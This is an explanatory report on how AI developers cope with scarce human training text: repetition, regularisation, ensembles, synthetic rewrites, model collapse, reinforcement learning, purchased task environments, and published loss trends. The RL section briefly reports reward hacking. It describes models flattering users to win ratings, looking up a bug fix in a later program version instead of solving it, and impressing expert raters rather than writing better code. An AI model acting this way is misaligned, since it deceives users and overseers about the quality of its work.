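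They then increased weight decay, a setting that pulls the model's parameters slightly towards zero at every step, making it harder to memorise text. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs tuned together, larger models were always better, and the fitted curve levelled off at a loss of 3.43. By their estimate, the standard method would need 2.29 times as much text to reach that loss.

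An ensemble did better still. To build one, a developer trains several models separately on the same text, varying the random starting point or the order of documents, and averages their predictions. Each model learns somewhat different patterns, so the average is better than any one model. Three models of 300 million parameters together did better than the limit for a single model of any size. If both the number and the size of the models grew without limit, the estimated loss would be 3.17. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach that loss.

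Those two figures come from extending curves to infinitely large models. Kim and colleagues actually reached savings of 2.09-fold with a single 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3.75-fold with an ensemble of five such models. When they repeated the experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, the estimated savings stayed above twofold for single models and fivefold for ensembles.

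Running an ensemble takes as much compute as running all its members, which would be a problem for a company with many users. Distillation avoids most of this compute. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained a single new model on both this text and the original. The new model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of its advantage. Distillation also helped when the text came from a single model. A 300-million-parameter model trained on real text plus the output of another model of the same size reached a loss of 3.43, about the same as the estimated limit for single models without distillation.

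Other groups have since confirmed that weight decay matters and found further improvements. Lovelace and colleagues found that a weight decay ten times the usual value cut their overfitting constant P by about 70%. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second training exercise in which the model predicts the next token after some earlier tokens have been randomly blanked out. They trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens. When combined with strong weight decay, the exercise helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

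*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) examines batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates to its parameters. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a billion unique tokens of training data, the best batch size was 64 sequences, while public training recipes for models of about that size use 512 to 2,048. Smaller batches make each update noisier, which seems to hold back memorisation. Using the best batch size raised the number of useful epochs from 8 to 20 and cut loss from 3.12 to 2.98. Cutting the documents into new sequences for every epoch, along with stronger weight decay on the part of the model that represents individual tokens, raised that number to 32 and cut loss to 2.95.

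If a fivefold saving held for the largest models, a given stock of text would last a little under two years longer, assuming demand for text again grew 2.4-fold a year. This would add to the gain from ordinary repetition, because Kim and colleagues had already chosen the best number of epochs for the standard method they compared against.

### Diffusion language models

Some researchers think diffusion language models would make better use of scarce text. An ordinary language model always predicts the next token from those before it, while a diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random throughout a passage. The hidden tokens change with each epoch, so the same passage gives the model a new prediction task every time.

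*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in single-pass runs with up to 11 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, diffusion models needed two to five times as much text as ordinary ones for the same compute. But they tolerated far more repetition. Based on more than 21,000 further runs, the paper estimates that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could train on a trillion tokens for about 1,100 epochs before its loss began to rise. Training a model that small for that long would take about 7 × 10^25 operations by the usual rule of thumb, which is close to the 10^26 that Anthropic gives as an upper limit for most of its recent models.

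Much of the apparent advantage of diffusion may come from weak comparisons. Earlier studies used the usual low weight decay for both kinds of model, and Xu and colleagues reproduced diffusion's advantage under that setting. With 100 million unique tokens and 257 million parameters, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary one 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the model's true loss, so the ordinary model's small lead may not be real. The two kinds were also about equal at 140 million and 664 million parameters. At these sizes, developers who already use strong weight decay would therefore reduce the text they need by little or nothing if they switched to diffusion. Randomly hiding text still seems to have some value in itself, since the blanking exercise that improved ordinary models is based on the same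 idea.

### Do the results hold for the largest models?

The experiments are tiny compared with commercial training runs. The largest disclosed training set has about 40 trillion tokens, 25,000 times as many as the largest that Kim and colleagues used. The experiments have not been getting much bigger, either. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (November 2026) tested ensembles of models with 11 million to 170 million parameters on at most 100 million tokens.

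| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Most unique text (tokens) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion | 178 billion | Four passes nearly as good as new text |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 1.6 billion | Two to five times less text needed |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 6 billion | Strong weight decay cuts the overfitting penalty by 70% |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 400 million | 1.3 times less text needed; no clear gain from diffusion |
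| Chai and Xiong | 2 billion | 1 billion for the largest model | Best number of epochs falls from 15 to 4 as models grow |
| Min | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | Useful epochs rise from 8 to 32 |

In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) tested how well such formulas extrapolate. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to the lower-compute runs in several published collections and used it to predict the loss of the tenth that used the most compute. On the original Chinchilla runs, the typical error was about 2.3% of the loss. At a loss of 1.756, that would be an error of 0.04, which is larger than the whole gain of 0.030 in the worked example. On the runs with repeated text, the error was about 9%. Their own formula, which has a term for overfitting, had the smallest error in 16 of 18 tests.

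In those tests the formula had to predict only slightly beyond the data, but a run on 300 trillion tokens would use 600 times as much text as the largest run behind the Chinchilla formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute widens between the small runs used to fit it and the large run it predicts. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed something similar in their own data, where the smallest models gave a different optimum from the largest.

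The advice on how to divide compute between parameters and text has held up better than the predicted losses. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original method and data in several ways and confirmed the main result. So the worked example's pattern of steadily smaller gains from larger models is more trustworthy than any particular loss in it.

Researchers also disagree about that shape in a more basic way. In the Chinchilla formula, a shortage of text adds the same amount to the loss of small and large models. Xu and colleagues found that it adds more to the loss of large models, even with strong weight decay. If that is true of much larger models, making a model bigger on fixed text would bring less than the 50-fold equivalent. In Bryant and Liu's formula, models even get worse as they grow beyond a certain size, whatever the compute. Kim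 and colleagues found no such limit when they tuned weight decay for each size, though their largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

The finding about four epochs is the most likely to hold for commercial models. It has held for models of up to 8.7 billion parameters, and the harm from repetition seems to depend more on the ratio of unique text to parameters than on model size. That ratio is higher for commercial models than for most of the models in the experiments, so repetition should harm them less.

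The larger savings are harder to reproduce on bigger datasets because they need so much compute. The single model with which Kim and colleagues halved the text they needed had 140 times the compute-optimal number of parameters and went over its data eight times, so it used about 1,100 times the compute of an optimal single pass over the same text. With 100 trillion unique tokens, the same proportions would require a model of 700 trillion parameters and about 3 × 10^30 operations, almost 70 times the largest run Epoch AI expected for 2028. Developers will probably reach a data ceiling long before they have that much compute to spare, so in the first years after reaching it they could achieve only part of the saving.

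Time is another obstacle, because training updates a model one step at a time and small batches require many more steps. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion unique tokens, would take more than 20 years to reach its best loss. Larger batches would shorten the run but give up some of the benefit.

These methods should be useful much sooner for text that is already scarce, such as mathematics, where a developer has far more compute than data. Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, using smaller batches, repetition and an ensemble of eight models. The ensemble averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for the same model after ordinary training on 73 billion tokens. Weight decay did not help here, and about half of the improvement over ordinary training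 on the 4 billion tokens came from smaller batches and repetition alone. But repeating a small specialist collection inside a much larger training set can also do harm. Hernandez and colleagues, cited by Muennighoff and colleagues, found that repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times made a model significantly worse.

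## What can replace human text

Developers can get more out of the same human writing by repeating it, training larger models and choosing better training settings. They can also have models write new text or practise on tasks that a computer marks, and they can pay people for data that was never on the web.

### Text written by models

Synthetic text is already common in training sets, and developers make it in two ways. They can give a model an existing document and ask for the same content in another form, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. Or they can give it only a topic and ask for something new, such as a textbook chapter. Unlike a rewrite, the new chapter has no human-written source to draw facts from, so its content is either learned in training or made up.

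*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared rewritten web text with synthetic textbook chapters by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. When the training set was large, a mixture of one-third rewrites and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster. Rewrites alone were no faster than web text, and textbook chapters alone were clearly worse. A mixture with one-third textbooks beat plain web text once the training set passed about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds textbooks did not beat it at any size tested.

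The speed-up from rewriting is probably smaller in commercial training, because Kang and colleagues compared the rewrites with unfiltered web pages. Rewriting turns messy pages into clean prose, and developers already get some of that benefit from filtering.

### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic text is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose information about the original human text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, demonstrated it with OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They first trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next model on that output. They repeated this for several generations.

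The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real Wikipedia text, and later models did worse. The fifth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. The damage was minor when Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10% of the original articles into every generation's training set.

Collapse happens mainly because a finite sample misses rare things. Suppose a fact appears in one of every million sentences, and a model writes a million sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case the next model can't learn it from that text. A lost fact does not come back, and more facts can be lost the same way in each generation. Rare material disappears first, and the text becomes more uniform over time. Shumailov and colleagues generated text by searching for the most likely continuation,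 which probably sped this up.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers do not throw away their old data each time they train a model. They trained series of models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous training set, loss rose with each generation. When they added the output to all the earlier data, loss stayed level or fell. Size alone did not explain the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the replacement sets were as large as the accumulated ones.

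Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved the result for a simple linear model. If new data replace old data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If data accumulate, the second generation adds only a quarter as much error as the first, and the third adds a ninth. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the error stays bounded however many generations there are.

Their language experiment is weaker evidence about rare knowledge, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories. In a similar test on pictures of faces, error gradually rose even when the data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

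Avoiding collapse is also not enough, because developers want synthetic text to make the model better. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which models trained on accumulated synthetic data were worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) stresses the need for a high enough share of real data.

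The proof concerns a simplified setting in which the synthetic data are a slightly wrong copy of the real data, which may be why it seems to conflict with the benefits that Kang and colleagues measured. In that setting, more of the same mixture can't remove the error, so progress eventually stops, though perhaps far beyond the level a developer would reach anyway. Rewrites also differ from a faulty copy because each one begins with a human document. Kang and colleagues saw no damage from rewrites in a single round of training, but mixtures with generated textbooks did show patterns that the theory of collapse predicts.

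AI text is unlikely to replace human text completely, because the web pages and books written before ChatGPT still exist. New text is the bigger worry, because more than a third of the web pages published since ChatGPT's launch show significant signs of AI authorship, according to Pew Research Center figures cited in *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026). The stock of human text is therefore growing more slowly than the web.

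### How much human text rewrites can stand in for

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tested rewrites of human text as extra training data. They took 200 million tokens of web text, had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite each document up to 32 times, and trained 300-million-parameter models on the originals and rewrites together. Loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41. By their estimate, reaching that loss without rewrites would have taken 1.48 times as much human text. The gain levelled off at about 32 rewrites per document.

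Kim and colleagues got more from the same documents by making them longer. In the best version, the model explained at 32 points in a document how the next part followed from what came before, and the researchers inserted these explanations into the text. Training on the longer documents worked as well as training on 1.80 times as much human text. The comparison already allowed for the best number of repetitions, so this gain adds to the gain from repetition. If it held for the largest models, text would run out about eight months later, again assuming that demand grew 2.4-fold a year.

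There is some doubt that it would hold. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that paraphrases lose value as models grow and as human text becomes more plentiful relative to model size. They add a term to the Chinchilla formula for the text that a developer derives from the human text:

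L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η × D′)^β

Here D′ is the number of derived tokens, and η is the value of each relative to a new human token. As D′ grows, η falls, so the total benefit approaches a limit. At 20 human tokens per parameter, their constants imply that unlimited paraphrasing helps at most as much as adding about 70% more human text for a model with 600 million parameters, and only about 3% more for one with 7 billion.

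In October 2026, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, published a different formula and tested it on a much larger model:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(S) + F(S, D, T)

S is the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and T is the number of different human tokens available. E, the lowest possible loss, now depends on S. F is a penalty for repeating human text. Roberts and colleagues also counted the compute spent on rewriting, which earlier scaling laws had left out.

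They first looked at developers who have plenty of human text. For general web text, the best share of rewrites in the training data rose from under 10% in a run of 3 × 10^18 operations to 32% in a run of 10^22. They then trained a 22-billion-parameter model at the predicted best share. Its loss was within 1.1% of the forecast and lower than that of the same model trained on human text alone (0.983 bits per byte against 1.061). The model trained with rewrites also beat the model that wrote them on 10 of 16 kinds of text, using about a tenth of that model's training compute.

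Roberts and colleagues present this run as evidence against the projection that paraphrasing stops helping above 7 billion parameters, but it is only partial evidence because the model wasn't short of human text. Computer code, one of the 16 test sources, accounted for about a third of the improvement. Code was scarce in the human text but plentiful in the rewriter's own training data. The gain was about 1% on Wikipedia and zero on a standard collection of English web pages. The rewrites seem to have helped mostly by filling gaps in the particular set of human text used in this run.

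In a second set of experiments, closer to a data ceiling, Roberts and colleagues trained models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters using only 5 billion human tokens. Each model's rewrites came from a model of the same size, trained on the same 5 billion tokens plus 1,000 sample rewrites from a stronger model. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites in the training mix rose from 13% with enough compute for three passes over the human text to 71% with enough for 24. Training on human text alone began to make models worse after about three passes, but at every model size the best mix of human text and rewrites did better than the best run without rewrites.

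Every rewrite came from the same 5 billion tokens, so a 71% share does not mean that a developer could do without 71% of its human text. With the rewrites, extra compute kept improving the models for longer, probably because a passage is harder to memorise when its wording keeps changing. These models had fewer than ten human tokens per parameter, less than half the usual compute-optimal ratio. Nobody has published a similar test with the ratios that commercial developers use, so the multiple of 1.5 to 1.8 is best read as an estimate for small models.

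Rewriting can take far less compute than training. The rewriter uses about two operations per parameter to read each token and another two to write one. Rewriting 100 trillion tokens with a 3-billion-parameter model would take about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, or about 1% of a 10^26-operation training run. Kang and colleagues found that rewriters larger than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better training text. But a developer may need many versions of each document, and *BeyondWeb* (2025) warns that good synthetic text can become extremely costly to make for larger models. It recommends rewriting good sources over adding weak ones, and finds that no single technique is enough by itself.

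The most persistent weakness of synthetic text is rare knowledge. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), small models trained on a larger model's output often fail on obscure facts and tend to make things up. Rewriting a document can restate the obscure facts it contains but can't add missing ones.

### Practice on tasks with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, the new information comes from a grader, a program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, and the tasks contain little text. For example, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained on about 53,000 mathematics problems. If the average problem is 100 tokens long, that is about 5 million tokens, the length of some 40 novels. They used up to 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on one run, and added compute by training on the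 same problems again.

The model learns by comparing its attempts at the same problem. Suppose 4 of its 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average score is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, there is no difference to learn from, so the tasks have to be ones the model solves sometimes but not always.

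Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter. Several wanted a model to succeed at a new task in at least 2% or 3% of its attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A model learns nothing more from tasks it has mastered, so a collection of tasks can lose its training value in a way that a collection of documents does not.

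Mathematics and programming came first because a computer can check the results. In a 2026 interview (*OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, The Transcript Desk), Pachocki added that mathematics problems can be as hard as one likes and still have a definite answer. This let OpenAI measure progress clearly, from simple exercises to research mathematics. Both fields also need little equipment, since many mathematics problems require no tools and public code repositories come with bugs, fixes and tests.

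Khatri and colleagues found that the gains follow an S-shaped curve:

gain = (A − R₀) × 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, A is the share it would solve with unlimited RL compute, and C is the compute spent. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, three times C_mid gives 75% of the gain and nine times gives 90%. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run correctly predicted the results over the next 50,000.

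The ceiling A holds only for a given model, method and set of tasks. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% just by doing one calculation at higher numerical precision, and larger models had higher ceilings. But if the model, method and tasks stay the same, more compute eventually yields almost no improvement, so further gains require harder tasks, a better method or a better starting model.

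Developers have been increasing RL compute quickly. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. Starting from 3.75%, RL compute can grow about 27-fold before it matches pretraining. After that, it can't grow much faster than the whole training budget.

A shortage of text would also affect RL indirectly. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with lower pretraining loss performed better after the same amount of RL, and that models trained on more tokens improved faster per unit of RL compute. RL can make up for some of the missing text, but it would probably improve a model more if the model had been pretrained on that text.

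### Whether practice helps with other work

Much paid work has no answer key. RL could replace a great deal of human text if a model that practises mathematics also becomes better at law or management. Otherwise, developers would need tasks and graders for every field.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested this by training two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not improve it generally.

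Cheng and colleagues also looked at whether RL teaches new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. One sign that it is making existing abilities more reliable is that a model solves more problems on its first try but fewer when it gets 1,024 tries at each. For example, a model that solves one problem 50% of the time and another 0.5% of the time would almost certainly solve both with 1,024 tries at each. If RL changes those chances to 90% and zero, the model's average on the first try rises from about 25% to 45%, but it can now solve only one of them. They saw this pattern often, especially in mathematics. But on a planning puzzle that Qwen had rarely solved before, training raised both its first-try score (from 3.8% to 9.9%) and its score with 1,024 tries (from 34% to 51%).

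To find out why, they compared the methods Qwen used before and after RL. When it answered a question 16 times, it used an average of 3.24 different methods before RL and 2.66 after. Yet about 13% of its answers after RL used a method that had not appeared in its 16 answers to that question before RL. Their explanation is that RL makes some methods more common across all tasks, which helps with new tasks that call for those methods and hurts with tasks that need a method the model has learned to avoid.

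These runs lasted only 200 training steps, compared with more than 7,000 in the longest run by Khatri and colleagues, and leading companies train on a much wider mix of tasks. The companies' results suggest more transfer, though the evidence comes partly from people with a stake in the answer. In the 2026 interview, Pachocki said that mathematical reasoning definitely carries over to AI research, and that OpenAI had seen "very encouraging signs" from RL in fields that are harder to grade. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes the major recent gains in capability to more RL compute.

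Independent measurements support large gains but provide less evidence about how widely they spread. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that scores on three of four measures rose two to three times as fast among reasoning models, which get heavy RL training, as among earlier models. All three measures emphasise mathematics and programming. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although there was less data to detect one. One supplier whom Barber and Denain interviewed had also noticed that skill in mathematics carries over less well than other skills.

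The evidence suggests that skills gained through practice carry over to work with similar steps, such as planning a long calculation or finding a mistake in an argument, but much less reliably to other work. AI companies seem to partly share this view, since they are paying for practice tasks in office work rather than waiting for skill in mathematics to carry over.

Outside mathematics and code, the grader is often another model that marks each attempt against a list of criteria. This extends RL to reports, presentations and customer service, but it also makes it easier for a model to score well without doing the task well. *Feeding the machine*, a press article on the data industry, describes models that learned to tell users they had made an excellent point because people rated such answers highly. Models can also cheat on tests of code. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look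 up the fix in a later version of the same program. Barber and Denain's interviewees named this problem, called reward hacking, as their main concern about quality, and it also has consequences for safety.

### Data made to order

If existing text and tasks don't cover a field, a company can pay for data that does. Practice environments are now a large part of this market. An environment is a simulated workplace in which a model can act, such as a copy of a travel website, a spreadsheet program or a financial data terminal. Each task in it has an instruction, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates, and a grader that checks the result. Barber and Denain report these prices:

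| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000 |
| One very complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the shared price |

Training on a task also costs money. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 in compute per task, which is more than most tasks cost to make, so a badly made task wastes more than the money spent making it.

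The best-known spending figure comes from The Information, a technology news outlet, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic was then spending only tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. It expected AI companies' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would still leave Anthropic below $500 million.

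Even $1 billion is small compared with what AI companies spend on computing. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure for all purposes, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At $1,000 a task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks, and training on them would cost another $2.4 billion in compute.

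Companies also pay experts to write example answers, compare a model's responses and correct its mistakes. *Feeding the machine* puts annual revenue at more than $1 billion for Surge, one of the largest suppliers of this work, and $870 million for its rival Scale. Both figures come from press reports rather than audited accounts, and they include the suppliers' margins. Surge pays its workers about $30 an hour, which is far too much to pay for text in bulk, so AI companies are paying for judgement and specialist knowledge.

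Recordings of people at work could capture what they do but don't write down. Companies that make AI products have an advantage because they can see how customers use those products. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can turn its users' activity into training tasks. Software companies such as Benchling, Shopify and Stripe have formed partnerships with AI developers that probably involve similar work. Other companies refuse to cooperate, including Amazon, which has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping tool. There seem to be no reliable public figures on how much AI companies spend on recordings of office work.

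Robotics relies on recordings the most, because robot experience was never available to collect in bulk the way text was on the web. Lorica describes one company that trained on more than a million hours of human video. The company had to expand its processing capacity from 14,000 to 440,000 hours of recordings a week. Another project turned about 1,900 hours of first-person video into more than 18,000 hours of robot training data by converting the human movements into robot movements and drawing robot arms into the picture. Its developers still had to mix in demonstrations by real robots.

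In every part of this market, quality is harder to buy than quantity. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that they could find experts easily enough but struggled to manage them, check their work and stop them from using chatbots to do it. Many of the website copies for sale are too buggy to use for training.

### From a fixed ceiling to a rising cost

Web text has cost developers very little per token, but the supply is finite. A company can always buy more data made to order, so training is then limited by the price of each further improvement rather than by a lack of data.

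That price is likely to rise as models improve. Easy tasks stop being useful once a model can do them, and harder ones take more of an expert's time to write and check. Fewer people can also set a useful task as models approach the level of the best specialists. The prices that Barber and Denain report vary widely. At $200 per task, $1 billion buys 5 million tasks, but at $20,000 it buys only 50,000. Text itself is also likely to cost more. Lorica describes a system, still in private testing, that lets a website quote a price to a crawler before granting access.

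Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on data and each year needs 2.4 times as much data as the year before, the rate at which training sets once grew. After three years it would spend about $14 billion a year at constant prices, or about $110 billion if the price per task also doubled every year. A growing compute budget might cover the first amount, but probably not the second. The effect on AI progress therefore depends on whether the price of tasks rises faster than their usefulness.

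Some costs should fall because models can already write much of the code for an environment, a maker can sell the same environment to several companies, and a single copy of an office program can be used for hundreds of tasks. A successful attempt at a task can also serve as training text for later models. It is safer than most synthetic text because a grader has checked it against something outside the model.

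A rising cost would also affect fields unevenly. Companies will pay first for skills they can sell and measure, which is why Barber and Denain expect growth in tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. A field with few customers or no agreed standard of good work may get little data, even if the data could technically be made.

### Skills that stay scarce

Practice can replace some of the unwritten knowledge described earlier. Mathematicians rarely publish their abandoned attempts, but a model practising on hard problems produces millions of its own attempts, and a grader can identify the ones that failed. The same is true of most computer work that has a quick and definite result.

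Human text is harder to replace as a source of rare facts. Synthetic text tends to leave them out, and reinforcement learning teaches a model to use what it knows but gives it few new facts. An expert could write down the customs of a provincial court or the faults of an old machine, but each fact would interest few users, so the cost per user would be high.

Training material for work with slow results is scarce for a different reason. RL needs many attempts from the same starting point, and nobody can hire the same manager 16 times or treat the same patient 16 ways and wait five years to compare the results. Pachocki says that even when the goal of a year-long project is clear, it is hard to know what to do on the first day. He is optimistic that models will learn to judge partial progress, which would make it much easier to train them on such work.

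Taste and judgement pose the same difficulty on a smaller scale. When many programs pass the same tests, an experienced engineer will prefer the one that will be easier to change later. Experts can rate the programs, but they disagree, and a model trained on their ratings may learn to impress them rather than to write better programs.

Physical skill is the furthest behind. Video shows an electrician's hands but not what they feel, and robots have to gather that experience in real time, wearing out as they do. Nearly every kind of training data for negotiation is scarce. The decisive moments are rarely recorded, the result may not be clear for years, and a simulated opponent is only another model trained on the same incomplete text.

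## Whether progress has slowed so far

If a data ceiling were already holding developers back, the effect would appear first in loss. Each increase in compute would lower loss by less than the one before, until loss barely fell at all. Capability gains would slow too, unless reinforcement learning (RL) or another input compensated.

The effect of a data ceiling would be hard to detect in the first year or two. In the worked example, a developer has 300 trillion tokens and can get no more. If its compute grows fourfold in a year and it spends the increase on a larger model, loss falls by 0.0112, compared with 0.0127 if new text were available. The ceiling therefore reduces the first year's progress by only 11%. The reduction is 32% in the second year and 47% in the third.

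A sharper test compares successive tenfold increases in compute. According to the Chinchilla formula, each increase reduces loss by about 70% as much as the previous one if the developer can get enough text, and by about 46% as much if the amount of text is fixed. The leading companies rarely publish how much compute each training run used, so outsiders can't apply this test to their models and have to look at loss over time instead.

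If compute grows at a steady rate, the formula predicts that loss will fall more and more slowly, whether or not training text is scarce. If the decline speeds up instead, compute has jumped, the developer has found better data or methods, or the measurement is misleading.

### The "data wall" of 2024 and 2025

Talk of a "data wall" became common in late 2024. That November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, then called Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that a shortage of good new text was part of the reason. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that "there is no wall".

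A month later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, gave the idea its best-known form in a talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said the field had reached "peak data", because compute kept growing but there was only one internet. He predicted that pretraining as researchers knew it would end. He named several possible successors, including synthetic data and models that use more compute on each answer.

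OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest model at the time and cost $75 per million input tokens, 30 times as much as GPT-4o. Many people liked its writing, but smaller models trained heavily with reinforcement learning were better at mathematics and programming. Critics took this as a sign that larger pretraining runs no longer produced worthwhile gains. OpenAI withdrew the model from its API that July.

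None of this was good evidence about whether a shortage of training text had held the model back. OpenAI had not published the model's loss or the amount of text it used, and a high price or a lack of reinforcement learning can disappoint buyers as easily as a shortage of text can.

### OpenAI's loss measurements

OpenAI first published its loss figures on November 22, 2026, when Pachocki proposed loss as a common measure for pacing AI development. OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which the company says it kept out of training. The table below gives the values reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the probability the model typically gave the correct token.

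| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics (2026) | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the ability that Pachocki associates with each level. He links 0.99, for example, to the fluent conversation that made the first ChatGPT possible. He matched abilities to levels after the fact, so the list gives little guidance about what a model will be able to do at 0.70.

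METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, analysed the figures two days later. Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend gave METR multiples from 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

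Loss fell by an average of 0.022 a year, but unevenly. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about three and a half years' worth at the average rate. The main models after that hardly improved. Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference on OpenAI's chart between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

GPT-4.5 is the exception, with a loss close to that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than a year later. It was therefore the best predictor of text that OpenAI had released for about a year, even though critics had taken it as evidence that progress had hit a wall. Larger pretraining runs still lowered loss in early 2025, but OpenAI had not yet found a way to offer that loss at a price many customers would pay, and had not yet combined it with heavy RL.

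Sutskever's talk seems more accurate on this evidence than the criticism of GPT-4.5. As he had suggested, OpenAI's progress over the following year came mostly from RL and longer answers. But pretraining then improved again, faster than before.

### Anthropic's curve

The largest developers all draw training data from the same web, so Anthropic's figures help test whether a data shortage contributed to the years when OpenAI's figures were flat.

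On December 4, 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve next to OpenAI's, and both show loss falling over time. In an update to its earlier analysis, METR judged that Anthropic's loss, like OpenAI's, fell faster in 2026 than before, though the change was less clear. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

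The two companies used different test texts, so these curves can't show whose models predict text better, but their shapes can still be compared. If good text had run short in 2023 or 2024, Anthropic's loss should have levelled off too, and it did not. OpenAI's flat years more likely have a cause specific to OpenAI.

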